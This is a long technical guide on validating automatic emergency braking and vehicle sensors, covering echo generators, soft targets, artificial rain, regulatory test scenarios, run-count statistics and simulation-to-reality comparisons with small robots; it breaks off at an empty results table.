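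The size of that last fault is easy to estimate. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has 32 pixels per degree. If the simulated car turns at 20 degrees per second and the display shows 60 pictures a second, the scene shifts by about 11 pixels between pictures. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 40 m away covers only about 23 pixels, so the upper body could appear half a body width to one side of the legs. The shift is much smaller when the car approaches in a straight line.

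### Radar echo generators

A radar measures an object's distance from the time its signal takes to return. An echo generator receives that signal, delays it, changes its frequency slightly and sends it back. For an object at distance R approaching at speed v, the delay and frequency shift are

t = 2R/c and f = 2v/λ

where c is the speed of light and λ the radar's wavelength. An object 80 m away requires a delay of 0.53 microseconds. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, a 77 GHz radar needs a frequency shift of about 7 kHz. The strength of the returned signal represents the object's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar.

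Vehicle Dynamics International describes a commercial version by Rohde & Schwarz and Vector. A driving simulator sends its object list to the generator, and software compares the objects the radar detects with those in the list. This exposes errors in the radar and its processing. However, the radar cross-section comes from a model, so the test cannot show whether a real pedestrian reflects less than the model assumes. The test also omits false echoes from guard rails and bridges unless someone adds them.

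Direction is harder to imitate than distance. A simple generator switches between antennas at fixed angles. If they are 5 degrees apart, an object 30 m away jumps sideways in steps of 2.6 m, too coarse to imitate a pedestrian crossing the road. *Arbitrary Angle of Arrival in Radar Target Simulation* (2021) proposes combining echoes from two neighbouring antennas so that the object can appear between them.

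The generator itself also reflects radar. In tests by Aust and colleagues, the radar detected the generator's antennas perhaps 50 cm in front of it. A radar that detects nothing else normally reports a fault, as if dirt were blocking it, so the generator adds artificial noise to prevent this. The radar still recognised a simulated car at 30 m, although neither the noise nor the signal strength matched the simulation. Aust and colleagues conclude that echo generators are suitable for testing complete systems in dangerous scenarios. But a car at 30 m is an easy target. The added noise could hide the much weaker echo of a pedestrian farther away, or a signal that is too strong could make the pedestrian too easy to detect.

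### Virtual objects in live data

In a mixed-reality test, the background and its sensor noise are real. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) uses live camera images from a full-size car. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco inserted virtual objects into both the camera and lidar data of a small vehicle. They found the sensor data more realistic than in the other partly simulated tests, but realistic data do not guarantee the same failure rate as real driving.

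Software that adds a virtual object to a camera image has to draw it in the right place, hide whatever is behind it and match the lighting. With lidar, the software must also delete the points behind the object. Otherwise, the detection software receives points from, for example, both a pedestrian and the wall behind them in the same direction.

Emergency braking makes it harder to place a virtual obstacle correctly in the camera image because the car's nose dips. Suppose the camera is 1.3 m above the road, the nose dips by 1 degree and the drawing software ignores this. A virtual pedestrian who should be 40 m away then appears too low in the image. Detection software that corrects for the dip and judges distance by where the feet meet the road would place the pedestrian at 26 m.

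The test can show that the detection software makes errors on a cluttered street, but not whether the sensor would have registered the virtual pedestrian at all, for example against a low sun.

### Soft targets on drive-over robots

A soft target reflects real light and radar signals, so the whole sensing chain has to process them. Laboratories mount the target on a drive-over robot to represent moving traffic. THI's *Mobile robots for experimental ADAS tests* describes two such robots at CARISSMA, a vehicle safety centre in Ingolstadt, Germany. Both robots follow programmed paths and find their position with wheel sensors and corrected satellite signals.

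| | UFO Pro | UFO Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.30 × 1.80 m | 1.80 × 1.80 m |
| Weight | 235 kg | 165 kg |
| Top speed with a 3D dummy | 80 km/h | 55 km/h |
| Maximum acceleration | 2.2 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| Maximum braking | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

Neither platform can represent a car ahead that brakes at 8 m/s². They also need a lot of space. The UFO Pro takes at least 112 m to reach 80 km/h and 41 m to stop. On CARISSMA's 215 m track, that leaves 62 m, or 2.8 seconds, at full speed.

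The dummy has to resemble a road user to each type of sensor. For cameras, it needs a realistic outline, colours and details such as lights and wheels. For lidar, it needs a realistic shape and a surface that reflects near-infrared light as a real road user would. Foam and fabric reflect little radar, so a car target needs reflective material that produces echoes of the right strength from the right places. A pedestrian dummy also needs moving legs, because the changing speed of a walking person's legs produces a distinctive radar signal.

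The international standard for these targets is ISO 19206. Part 3 (ISO, 2021) sets requirements for three-dimensional car targets, which must represent a small or compact car from every direction. The requirements cover size, optical and radar properties, and heat for thermal cameras. The target's dimensions must also remain stable enough for cameras and radar to recognise it. Part 3 also limits the carrier's errors and movements, including pitching and vertical motion. The standard does not set test speeds or pass criteria.

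Part 1, ISO (2018), covers targets that represent only the rear of a car, and ISO confirmed it in 2024. Part 2, also ISO (2018), covers targets that represent a walking adult and a running child of six or seven, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. The review of part 3, ISO (2021), reached its closing stage in September 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for it. A laboratory should therefore state which edition its target meets.

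A target that meets the standard represents only a typical road user, so tests with it cannot show how the system reacts to an overturned lorry or a person pushing a bicycle. The equipment that moves the target can also affect the result, as happened with a towed cyclist dummy in a German test series.

### The same drives on a track and in a laboratory

That series is the *TWICE Dataset* by Novicki Neto, Reway and colleagues (2023). The team drove a small electric car through eight scenarios at CARISSMA and reproduced them in a laboratory with the same types of camera and radar. The dataset contains 135 track runs and 154 laboratory runs. The 19 extra laboratory runs are repeats of the cyclist scenario. On the track, the sensors could detect both the cyclist dummy and the car towing it. In the laboratory, the team simulated the scenario with and without the towing car.

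In the laboratory, an echo generator supplied the radar input, and the camera received its images either by cable or from a screen. The screen distorted the picture so much that the team had to recalibrate the camera. Even so, Reway compared paired track and laboratory drives and found that stimulating the real sensors from outside consistently gave results closer to the track than injecting data. This contradicts Haselhoff's view that injection is better for performance tests. Reway's comparison is stronger evidence because it measured both methods against real drives, and Haselhoff's company sells injection equipment. Reway's result still applies only to the equipment and scenarios tested.

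Perception mostly performed worse in the laboratory than on the track. Such a laboratory tends to produce spurious failures, which are safer than missed ones, but it could still miss some failures because perception did not always perform worse there. Reway considers laboratory tests a possible replacement for daytime drives, but not yet for drives in bad weather.

### Artificial rain

Test tracks make rain with sprinklers, including in the "real" rain runs in *TWICE*. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined whether sprinkler rain affects a lidar as natural rain does. They set a single-lane test facility to "drizzle" and measured the size, speed and number of drops at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 m area. Average intensity along the possible driving paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm per hour, which many weather services would call moderate to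 heavy rain.

The team compared the drops with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain. The artificial rain contained too many small, slow drops. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the six paths scored from 0.23 to 0.69.

The team then pointed a lidar at a dummy 20 m away and compared the results with recordings from natural rain, made with the same type of lidar and dummy. On the two wettest paths, the number and intensity of the returns were near or below the bottom of the natural range. On the path with the most realistic drops, the lidar recorded far more points than in natural rain, so realistic drops alone do not guarantee a realistic lidar response. Xia and colleagues recommend two other paths, which came closest to natural rain.

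The study describes the recommended paths as equivalent to natural rain of 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm per hour. These margins are too narrow. On the first path, nine measurements with a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm per hour give a standard error of about 0.6, even before the team's corrections for unrealistic rain. The second path lies between two measured ones, and the team interpolated its rain values, which smooths out variation. The study covers only one rain setting and leaves out cameras and radar.

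The rain intensity that a facility reports can be wrong too. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from the ROADVIEW project, in which a setting of 50 mm per hour produced 31.2 mm per hour at CARISSMA and 39 at PAVIN, a French facility. A car could pass a "50 mm per hour" test at either site without encountering that much rain.

### Why a small robot says little about radar at 80 m

At 110 km/h, with a delay of 0.6 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 77 m to stop, so its radar must recognise a stationary obstacle at around 80 m. A 1:20 robot would have to recognise the same obstacle at 4 m, where a typical indoor depth camera works well, so the scaled test reproduces the geometry but not the sensing task.

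For a small object, the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so the echo is 160,000 (20⁴) times weaker at 80 m than at 4 m. At 80 m, a radar that can only separate objects at least 4 degrees apart cannot reliably distinguish a pedestrian from a parked car less than about 5.6 m to the side. A depth camera at 4 m can easily show a gap between the two.

Radar and depth cameras also have different errors. Radar measures closing speed directly, but it also receives echoes from metal covers, guard rails and bridges. A depth camera has to calculate speed from successive distance measurements, which sunlight or a shiny floor may disturb. Replacing the depth camera with a real car radar would not solve the problem, because the laboratory walls are only a few metres away.

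Tests on the robot can show how the braking logic responds once an obstacle is on the object list. Finding the distance at which a car's radar adds the obstacle to that list requires tests with that radar.

### Checks before trusting an artificial obstacle

Aust and colleagues validate their models in the laboratory first, then on a proving ground and finally in traffic, and move on only when the previous stage succeeds. A tester can apply the same principle to an artificial obstacle with these checks:

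1. Run the test without the obstacle. Any detection that remains comes from the screen, the antennas, the robot or the room. With a soft target, drive the empty platform past the sensors as well.
2. Place a real object at several known distances, then reproduce it artificially. Compare the reported position, speed, size and type, and the moment of first detection. Include the farthest distance in the claim, where weak signals cause the most trouble.
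3. Run the same production detection software on real and artificial drives and compare its scores, as in *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap* (2020). Pictures that look realistic to a person may still confuse the software.
4. Repeat the real runs to find the normal variation. Bartholomew, Guenther and colleagues (2023), in *Prescan Extension Testing of an ADAS Camera*, used track tests to establish a normal range for a driver-assistance camera, then looked for late or missing reactions in front of a screen. They recommend repeating those cases on the track, since the screen may be at fault.
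5. Reproduce a case in which the real sensor fails. Aust and colleagues checked that a traffic light which was unrecognisable against the sun in reality was also unrecognisable in the simulation. If the artificial version is easy to detect, the test will miss real failures.
6. Compare the timing of all sensors. A bench from dSPACE shows the camera a screen while it inserts objects into the radar's computer, and keeps the two synchronised. If one input is 100 milliseconds late at 50 km/h, the camera and radar disagree by 1.4 m about the same stationary car.
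7. Check soft targets and rain systems again on the day of the test. A dummy may have lost its shape after several collisions, and wind or a blocked nozzle can change the rain.

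## Choosing braking scenarios and deciding how many runs are enough

Once the sensors respond correctly to an obstacle, the tester has to decide where to put it, how fast the vehicle should approach it and how many times to repeat the run. A test set for automatic emergency braking (AEB) also needs harmless situations, because a function that brakes for everything would pass a set of only impending collisions.

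### Official speeds and pass limits

UN Regulation No. 152 is a good starting point because it gives both the test speeds and the worst acceptable result. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, a list of the regulation's amendments, its 02 series took effect in September 2021 and added a test with a cyclist. Since 1 July 2026, countries that apply the regulation no longer have to accept approvals under the preceding series, except for vehicles that the change doesn't affect. The text reproduced by the Australian Government also includes a supplement due in January 2026. It sets these tests for a passenger car without a full load:

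| Scenario | Speed of the car | Other road user | Worst result that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 20, 42 and 60 km/h | Standing still | No contact from 20 or 42 km/h; impact at 35 km/h from 60 |
| Slower car | 30 and 60 km/h | Driving ahead at 20 km/h | No contact |
| Child on foot | 20, 42 and 60 km/h | Crossing at 5 km/h | No contact from 20 or 42 km/h; impact at 35 km/h from 60 |
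| Cyclist | 20, 40 and 60 km/h | Crossing at 15 km/h | No contact from 20 or 40 km/h; impact at 40 km/h from 60 |

A car can therefore pass the 60 km/h test and still hit a child at 35 km/h. Slowing from 60 to 35 km/h at 8 m/s² takes 11.5 m, which the car would cover in 0.69 seconds at its original speed. Stopping from 42 km/h takes 8.5 m, or 0.73 seconds at that speed. The regulation's limits for 45, 50 and 55 km/h give times of 0.65 to 0.69 seconds. In the tests with a stationary car or a child, the regulation thus requires hard braking from about 0.7 seconds before impact at speeds of 42 to 60 km/h. That is close to the last moment when the driver in the earlier example could still swerve. From 20 km/h, the car can brake much later, because stopping takes only 1.9 m, or 0.35 seconds at that speed.

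The US standard, FMVSS No. 127, is stricter in the version NHTSA published in 2024. The car must avoid contact in every test, including an approach to a stationary car at up to 80 km/h with no braking by the driver. Under that version, most carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but a laboratory should check for later amendments before using it. Euro NCAP awards points, so a laboratory that borrows its scenarios has to set its own pass limit.

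For the 60 km/h test, a dynamically similar 1:10 robot would drive at 5.3 m/s and be allowed to hit the target at up to 3.1 m/s. If the robot instead took the same time as the car for each manoeuvre, it would drive at 1.7 m/s and the impact limit would be 1.0 m/s.

### A braking car and a crossing child

The UN limits apply only if the car ahead is stationary or travels at constant speed. For scenarios in which it brakes, a tester can use the values from Euro NCAP's pre-2026 protocols, in which both cars drive at 50 km/h, 12 or 40 m apart, and the front car brakes at 2 or 6 m/s².

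At 6 m/s², the front car stops in 16.1 m. With a gap of 12 m, the car behind has 28.1 m to stop and needs 12.1 m of that to brake at 8 m/s², so its brakes must take hold within 1.15 seconds after the front car starts braking. With a gap of 40 m, it has 3.2 seconds. The short gap is better for detecting a function that reacts too slowly, but the target robot has to brake at 6 m/s², which is the maximum for both robots at CARISSMA.

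The crossing-child scenario tests prediction as well as detection. Without braking, the middle of the car's front would hit the child. If the car is 1.8 m wide, the child enters its path 0.65 seconds before impact. To stop in time from 42 km/h, the brakes must take effect 0.73 seconds before impact, when the child is still 11 cm outside the path. If the brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the function requests them, the request must come when the child is about half a metre outside. The function must therefore predict that the child will enter the path, which a test with a dummy already standing in the lane does not require.

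The regulation allows the point where the child and the car would meet to be off by 0.1 m, a distance the child walks in 0.07 seconds. At 1:10 scale, this tolerance shrinks to 1 cm, so the target robot's timing needs as much care as that of the robot standing in for the car.

### Situations in which the function must not brake

UN Regulation No. 152 describes four harmless situations:

- The car turns at a junction in front of an oncoming car that has stopped.
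- The car ahead turns off while the test car continues straight on.
- The car drives round a tight bend with a car, pedestrian or cyclist standing behind the outer guard rail.
- The car changes lane in front of a roadworks sign.

The regulation sets no pass limit for false-reaction scenarios. The manufacturer explains how the function avoids false reactions and supplies evidence, which may come from simulation. A laboratory therefore needs its own pass criterion, such as no braking request at any point.

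The bend is the hardest of the four for a function that relies on time to collision (TTC). In the regulation's example, the TTC to the person behind the rail is at most 1.6 seconds when the car starts to turn. Betschinske and Peters's function brakes partially when the TTC is below 1.6 seconds. Its prediction includes the car's turning rate, but that rate is still close to zero at the start of the bend, so the function could predict a collision with someone who is in no danger.

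The US standard adds a steel plate on the road and a gap between two parked cars. The plate mainly challenges radar, so a robot with only a lidar cannot test the function's response to it.

The tester should run the harmless situations and the collision scenarios with the same software release and settings. Raising a time-to-collision (TTC) threshold makes the function brake earlier for a real obstacle, but also more often for a harmless one. If a laboratory changed the threshold between the two sets, it could report that the function passed both, even if the function could not pass both at either threshold.

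### Runs near the boundary

In the 50 km/h example, the car stops in 16.2 m, so a run with the obstacle at 40 m only confirms the expected result. The most informative runs are close to the boundary between stopping and hitting. A tester can find this boundary by repeatedly testing the midpoint between a distance at which the car hits the obstacle and one at which it stops. If the car hits an obstacle that appears at 10 m and stops for one at 26 m, the next run uses 18 m. Five such runs narrow the range containing the boundary to half a metre.

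The tester should repeat the stop perhaps ten times at each of several distances around the pass/fail boundary, because varying delay can change the result there from run to run.

Halving becomes impractical when speed, distance, friction and the target's movement all vary. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to choose the runs. The first few runs, about two to five per parameter, are spread across the whole range. The model uses their results to predict the outcome of every untested combination and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The computer then picks a promising combination, simulates it and updates the model. For a motorway planner, this method needed one to two orders of magnitude fewer simulations than a full grid to find failures such as leaving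 the road.

Awasthi and colleagues search for the most dangerous result. To find the boundary between stopping in time and colliding, a tester would have the computer look for runs that just miss or just hit the obstacle. The model also assumes that similar scenarios have similar results. That assumption fails for a function with a sharp limit, such as the radar and camera prototype that ignores everything beyond 25 m.

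Testers cannot convert the failures found by such a search into a failure rate, because the search is designed to select difficult cases. The same applies to runs they place near the boundary by hand.

### What Waymo did to choose scenarios

The robotaxi company Waymo faced the same problem on a much larger scale before it started driverless services in San Francisco and central Phoenix. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company tested its software's responses to other road users' surprising actions, such as running a red light. In each of 35 groups of scenarios, the software had to cause no more collisions and no more serious injuries than a model of an attentive, sober human driver.

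Waymo built its scenarios from combinations of road users, manoeuvres and road layouts, then compared them with crash records, recordings of ordinary drivers and its own test drives. It added scenarios in which someone suddenly steps out of a crowd because groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, Arizona.

The team also checked whether its scenarios could distinguish good driving from bad. It gave the driver model several response times and compared how often each version crashed. If the versions' crash rates did not differ significantly in a group of scenarios, those scenarios were too easy or impossible to survive, and the team added others.

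A small laboratory can copy this check by deliberately slowing its AEB function by 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, this increases the stopping distance from 16.2 to 19.0 m. Only the original version stops in time for obstacles at 17 and 18 m, but both versions pass every test if all the obstacles are more than 19 m away.

Waymo's final set of more than 13,000 scenarios still had gaps. The team reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over from the software. The set did not cover 106 of them, about a quarter, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. A list a few engineers draw up in a meeting will probably have larger gaps, so they should compare it with crash records and recordings of traffic.

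Kusano and colleagues did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur in traffic, so the results can show whether the software did better than the driver model in a group of scenarios, but not how many crashes to expect per million kilometres.

### The Chalmers robot

*Development of a Driver-in-the-Loop Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Prototyping Platform* (Chouhan, Fäldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a much smaller scale. Six students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system in which a person drives a small robot remotely with a steering wheel and pedals, watching its camera images on a screen or in a virtual-reality headset. Meanwhile, an AEB function monitors the distance to obstacles.

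The function intervenes when the nearest lidar point ahead is closer than

d = 0.25·v + v²/(2 · 1.0) + 0.15

with d in metres and v in metres per second. This is the stopping distance for a delay of 0.25 seconds and a deceleration of 1.0 m/s², plus the 15 cm between the lidar and the front bumper. At 0.4 m/s the trigger distance is 33 cm, and at 0.8 m/s it is 67 cm. An image from the tests shows an intervention at 36 cm, which corresponds to about 0.44 m/s.

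Unlike a fixed distance, this trigger adapts to speed. However, the delay and deceleration are assumptions, and the team set the additional safety margin to zero. If the robot braked from 0.44 m/s at only 0.8 m/s², it would need about 2 cm more than the function allows and would touch the wall. A step test of the brakes would show whether the assumed deceleration is correct.

The function also reacts to the nearest point within 45 degrees of straight ahead. An object 30 cm away at 45 degrees is 21 cm to the side, so the robot might pass it safely. A slalom is therefore a useful test for unwanted braking.

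With an ordinary screen, the robot completed 20 laps without interruption. The team then did five runs with the driver wearing the headset, restarting the system before each one. Each run combined a lap, a slalom and emergency braking in front of a wall. Four runs succeeded. In the other, the robot entered what the team calls a "paralyzed" state, in which it stopped responding to the driver's commands while the camera images, lidar distances and braking warnings kept updating. If this happened while the robot was moving, it kept moving at constant speed until someone restarted the system.

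### Whether the frozen run counts

Chouhan and colleagues found no fault in their own code and suspect that software supplied with the robot caused the freeze. That is plausible, since it occurred only when the headset added to the system's load, but they did not find the cause.

The run's classification depends on the claim. If the claim is that the robot stops before the wall, the run is a failure, since a robot that doesn't respond to commands cannot be relied on to stop. If the claim is only that the function requests braking at the right distance, the run is void unless the log shows whether it did. For a claim about a car, the freeze is a spurious failure if it comes from software the car doesn't have. A tester can look for evidence of this by repeating the drive with the AEB function switched off. If the robot still freezes, AEB is not needed to cause the fault.

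A tester who voids runs can discard inconvenient results without meaning to. Before the first run, the tester should write down what makes a run void, such as a speed outside the tolerance or a loss of position tracking. These rules must also apply to successful runs, because someone who checks the logs only after a collision will find reasons to void collisions but miss the same faults in successful runs. The report should include void runs and their causes, and the tester should repeat them under the same conditions.

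Removing void runs can also bias the result if the platform fails under the same conditions that make the function's task difficult. For example, if crowded scenes overload the robot's computer, the remaining runs will mostly be easy ones.

UN Regulation No. 152 is similarly strict about failed runs. The testing organisation must help analyse the root cause of each failure and attach the analysis to its report. If a deviation in the test setup does not explain the failure, the organisation may test additional speeds.

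Kusano and colleagues found that the new software had more simulated collisions than the previous release in one group of pedestrian scenarios. The new software braked early and hard where the older release had passed close to the pedestrian. They considered this more cautious and did no further testing, since the group still met its criterion. The explanation may well be right, but testers rarely look as hard for one when the number of collisions falls. Kusano and colleagues reported the increase along with their explanation, so readers can judge for themselves.

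### What four successes in five runs can show

Chouhan and colleagues give a success rate of 80% and describe their results as indicative, not conclusive. A confidence interval shows how uncertain that 80% is. If p is the true probability of success in each run, the probability of at least four successes in five runs is

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If the frozen run counts as a failure, the result is four successes in five runs, and the 95% interval for the true success rate is about 28 to 99.5%. The probability of four or more successes is 2.5% at the lower end, as is the probability of four or fewer at the upper end. If the tester voids the frozen run, the result is four out of four and the interval is 40 to 100%. The interval is wide either way because there are so few runs, and this matters more than how the tester classifies one of them.

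Testers of a safety function usually want to show that failures are rare. If the failure probability is q, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 5%, the probability of seeing no failures drops below 5% at 59 runs. After 59 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. Dividing 3 by the number of successful runs gives a quick approximation of the limit.

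If the plan allows for some failures, it needs more runs:

| Failures allowed | Runs to show a failure rate below 5% | Runs to show a failure rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The tester has to choose a row of the table before starting. If a laboratory plans 59 runs but extends the test to 93 after one failure, a function that really fails in 5% of runs gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%. Sequential tests allow a decision after each result, but the tester also has to fix their stopping rules in advance.

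The official tests use far fewer runs. Under UN Regulation No. 152, a car needs two successes at each speed and load, and may repeat the test once if one of the first two runs fails. No more than 10% of all runs with car targets may fail. A passenger car is tested in ten combinations of scenario, speed and load. If runs were independent, a car with a 20% chance of failing each one would pass the whole set about 14% of the time, and a car with a 5% chance would pass about 88% of the time. The test is therefore good at detecting unreliable functions, but passing it cannot show that failures are rare.

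### Repeating one scenario is not sampling traffic

The figure of 59 holds only if the runs are independent and the tester sampled the same conditions that the claim covers. If a robot stops 59 times for the same box at the same speed on the same floor, the result puts an upper bound on the failure rate for that box, speed and floor, but not for a different obstacle such as a child in a dark coat.

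Runs can also share a hidden cause of failure. Suppose a laboratory does 60 runs over three days and calibrates the lidar once each morning. If the likely fault is a bad calibration, the laboratory has only three independent samples. Three successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63%.

For a broader claim, the tester can draw the speed, distance, target and lighting of each run at random from stated ranges. The 5% limit then applies to the average over those ranges, which can hide a serious weakness. For example, if each run has a 4% chance of including a target in dark clothing, a function that always misses such targets but has no other failures is still within the limit, with an overall failure rate of 4%. There is also a 9% chance that none of the 59 runs will include dark clothing.

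A possible remedy, based on Waymo's groups, is to set a separate limit for each important kind of scenario. Five groups of 59 runs make 295 runs in total. A robot laboratory that does fifty runs an afternoon could finish them in about six afternoons, whereas a test track would need far more time and money.

### Why unwanted braking needs distance driven

The relevant measure for unwanted braking is how often the function brakes without reason per kilometre of normal driving, not the number of runs, because the trigger may be something no tester thought of. The tester therefore needs to know the distance driven as well as the number of events.

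Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain how to calculate that distance. They start from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise from the limits of a function even when nothing is broken. In its AEB example, unwanted braking must not be more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If A is the acceptable number of events per kilometre and α the accepted probability of passing a function that is not good enough, the distance to drive without a single event is

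distance = −ln(α)/A

For one event per million kilometres and α = 5%, the required distance is 3 million km. At an average of 50 km/h, that takes 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years of continuous driving. A 1:10 scale robot that runs on the same timescale as the car would need just as long. Its laboratory also lacks the bridges, signs and parked cars that cause unwanted braking on real roads, so the result would be weak evidence of the rate there.

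The function fails the test if it brakes unnecessarily before the end. After a serious event, engineers have to modify the function and restart the test from zero. Betschinske and colleagues point out that simply driving farther has the same flaw as extending the 59 runs.

### Splitting the risk into parts

Betschinske and colleagues review ways to reduce this distance, and two of them divide the risk into parts that can each be supported by separate evidence. The first uses the fact that most unwanted braking does no harm, because a rear-end collision also requires a car close behind whose driver cannot stop in time. Suppose a car is close behind in one case out of ten, and its driver fails to stop in one of five such cases. One unwanted braking event in 50 then leads to a collision, so the acceptable rate of unwanted braking is 50 times the acceptable rate of collisions, and the test distance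 falls from 3 million km to 60,000 km.

The second divides the failure itself into a chain of events. Before an AEB function brakes unnecessarily, it must first predict a collision that would not happen. The rate of unwanted braking is therefore

rate of false predictions × probability that a false prediction leads to braking

Each factor can have its own test and its own error probability. If both have 97.5% confidence, the product has at least 95%.

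Suppose the limit is again one unwanted braking event per million kilometres. Engineers replay 3,700 recorded false predictions through the function's decision logic, and none causes braking. This shows that fewer than one in 1,000 false predictions leads to braking. The car can then make up to one false prediction per 1,000 km and stay within the limit, and this rate is much quicker to check. If the car makes ten false predictions in 18,400 km, its rate is below one per 1,000 km with 97.5% confidence.

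At one false prediction per 1,000 km, recording the 3,700 needed takes 3.7 million km of driving, more than the direct test. The method saves driving only if the recordings already exist, for example from an earlier car model. The new car would then have to make the same kinds of false prediction as the old one. Betschinske and colleagues say there is not yet a way to demonstrate this.

The calculation also assumes that every unwanted braking event starts with a false prediction, that events occur independently at a constant average rate, and that the test routes represent the roads on which customers will drive. The first method further assumes that a car is equally likely to be close behind in every situation. If false predictions are most common in dense traffic, where cars follow closely, one in ten is too optimistic. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed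 can completely replace driving on real roads.

A robot laboratory can use the same division for missed braking. The rate of missed braking is the frequency of dangerous crossings by children multiplied by the probability that the function fails to brake for one. The laboratory estimates the probability, and traffic recordings supply the frequency. If 59 varied runs put the probability below 5% and a dangerous crossing occurs once per 100,000 km, the function should fail to brake less than once per 2 million km. For this estimate to hold, the runs must cover the crossings that really happen, and the car must fail to brake no more often than the robot does. The traffic figure also needs its own margin of error.

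## Comparing simulated and mixed tests with real runs of the same robot

Even a large number of laboratory runs is misleading if the simulated robot passes where the real one would fail. The most direct check is to give the robot the same task in simulation and in reality and compare the results. Few researchers extend this comparison to whether the robot passed the test. In the mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 132 of 235 studies compared simulated and real data directly, but only 8 reported how often the system passed or a human had to take over, and 26 reported a collision rate.

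### Matching the runs

The comparison should start with the real robot alone. *Development and verification of a simulation for leveraging results* (2019) first asks how accurately a real robot repeats its own performance from the same start, and only then whether the simulation gives the same results. If a robot stops anywhere between 10 and 16 cm from a box in identical runs, a simulated stop at 13 cm is as close a match as anyone can expect. The rest of the procedure keeps everything equal except the test mode:

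1. Use the same software, settings and computer in every mode. Otherwise, a difference in computing time looks like a fault in the simulation.
2. Write down what counts as a failure and measure it the same way in every mode, throughout the run. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, tested AI agents that operate smart-home devices. Their simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. A robot that bumps into a box and rolls back would similarly pass a test that checks only its final position.
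3. Start the robot from the same marked position and speed, and copy the measured position, size and weight of each obstacle into the simulator. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a comparison of simulated and real robot arms, the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved more easily. One control program put an object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but only 3 of 9 real ones.
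4. Alternate between the modes and check the robot's condition. If all the real runs come last, they also get the weakest battery. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, recharged their robot whenever its battery fell below 12 volts. It then had to complete two normal laps before testing continued.
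5. Repeat every scenario several times in each mode, then compare the motion, the sensor data and the verdicts.

To compare pass/fail verdicts, the tester should report four counts: both runs pass, both fail, only the real run fails (a missed failure), and only the simulated run fails (a spurious failure). An agreement rate alone doesn't show which error is more common.

### Why a small trajectory error can change the verdict

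Suppose a simulated robot stops 4 cm before a box and the real one rolls 5 cm farther. The error is small compared with a 2 m approach, but the real robot hits the box. If the simulated robot had stopped 50 cm away, even a 20 cm error would not have changed the test result.

In *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers*, Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues (2019) give a rule for allowing for the difference between simulated and real runs. If the simulated and real positions never differ by more than a distance D, the tester enlarges every obstacle in the simulation by D. If the simulated robot avoids the enlarged obstacles, the real robot will avoid the original ones. With D = 5 cm, a simulated stop 8 cm from a box means that the real robot will also avoid the box. A simulated stop 4 cm away doesn't show whether the real robot would hit it, so the tester has to repeat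 the test with the real robot.

D is hard to find because it must be the largest difference across every situation the claim covers, and the largest difference in eight runs may be smaller than that. A single large but harmless difference also makes D so big that few simulated passes count. Ghosh and colleagues therefore look only at cases where the real system fails and the model passes, and measure by how much the model cleared the obstacle. This gives a smaller margin that is still safe. However, their case studies with a quadrotor and a car used simulators in place of the real vehicles, so they do not show how well the method works on hardware.

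Timing matters as well as position. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) measures how close a model and its implementation are in both time and space. If a robot follows the right path half a second late, the delay makes no difference in a test with a parked car, but it can determine whether the robot hits a crossing pedestrian.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) sets out which safety properties of a model also hold for the real system. If the positions the model can reach at each moment include all those the real robot can reach, and the model never touches the obstacle, then the robot never touches it either. A requirement about the order of events within one run may need a stricter match, in which the model can reproduce every complete real run. A simulation that always produces the same stop does not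 meet even the weaker condition, because real stops vary.

### One small car in four test modes

In September 2025, Lambertenghi and colleagues published a comparison that follows most of this procedure. They drove a Donkeycar with a camera and a lidar-like depth sensor on a 4 by 4 m indoor track while wall-mounted cameras recorded its position 100 times a second. They then repeated the drives in software-in-the-loop (SiL), vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) and mixed-reality tests. The driving software ran on the same workstation in every mode.

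The team tested two driving systems. The modular one finds obstacles in the depth data, plans a path around them and follows it, using the wall cameras to locate the robot. The end-to-end one is a single neural network, trained on 50 real laps in the same room, that converts camera images directly into driving commands. Both systems steer around obstacles instead of stopping.

In the easier scenario, two stationary obstacles stood on straight sections. In the harder one, the first stood on a bend and the second immediately after it. A third scenario took place in an unfamiliar room with a different track, floor colour and background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane. The table gives the number of failures and total runs.

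| Driving system and scenario | Real | SiL | ViL | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
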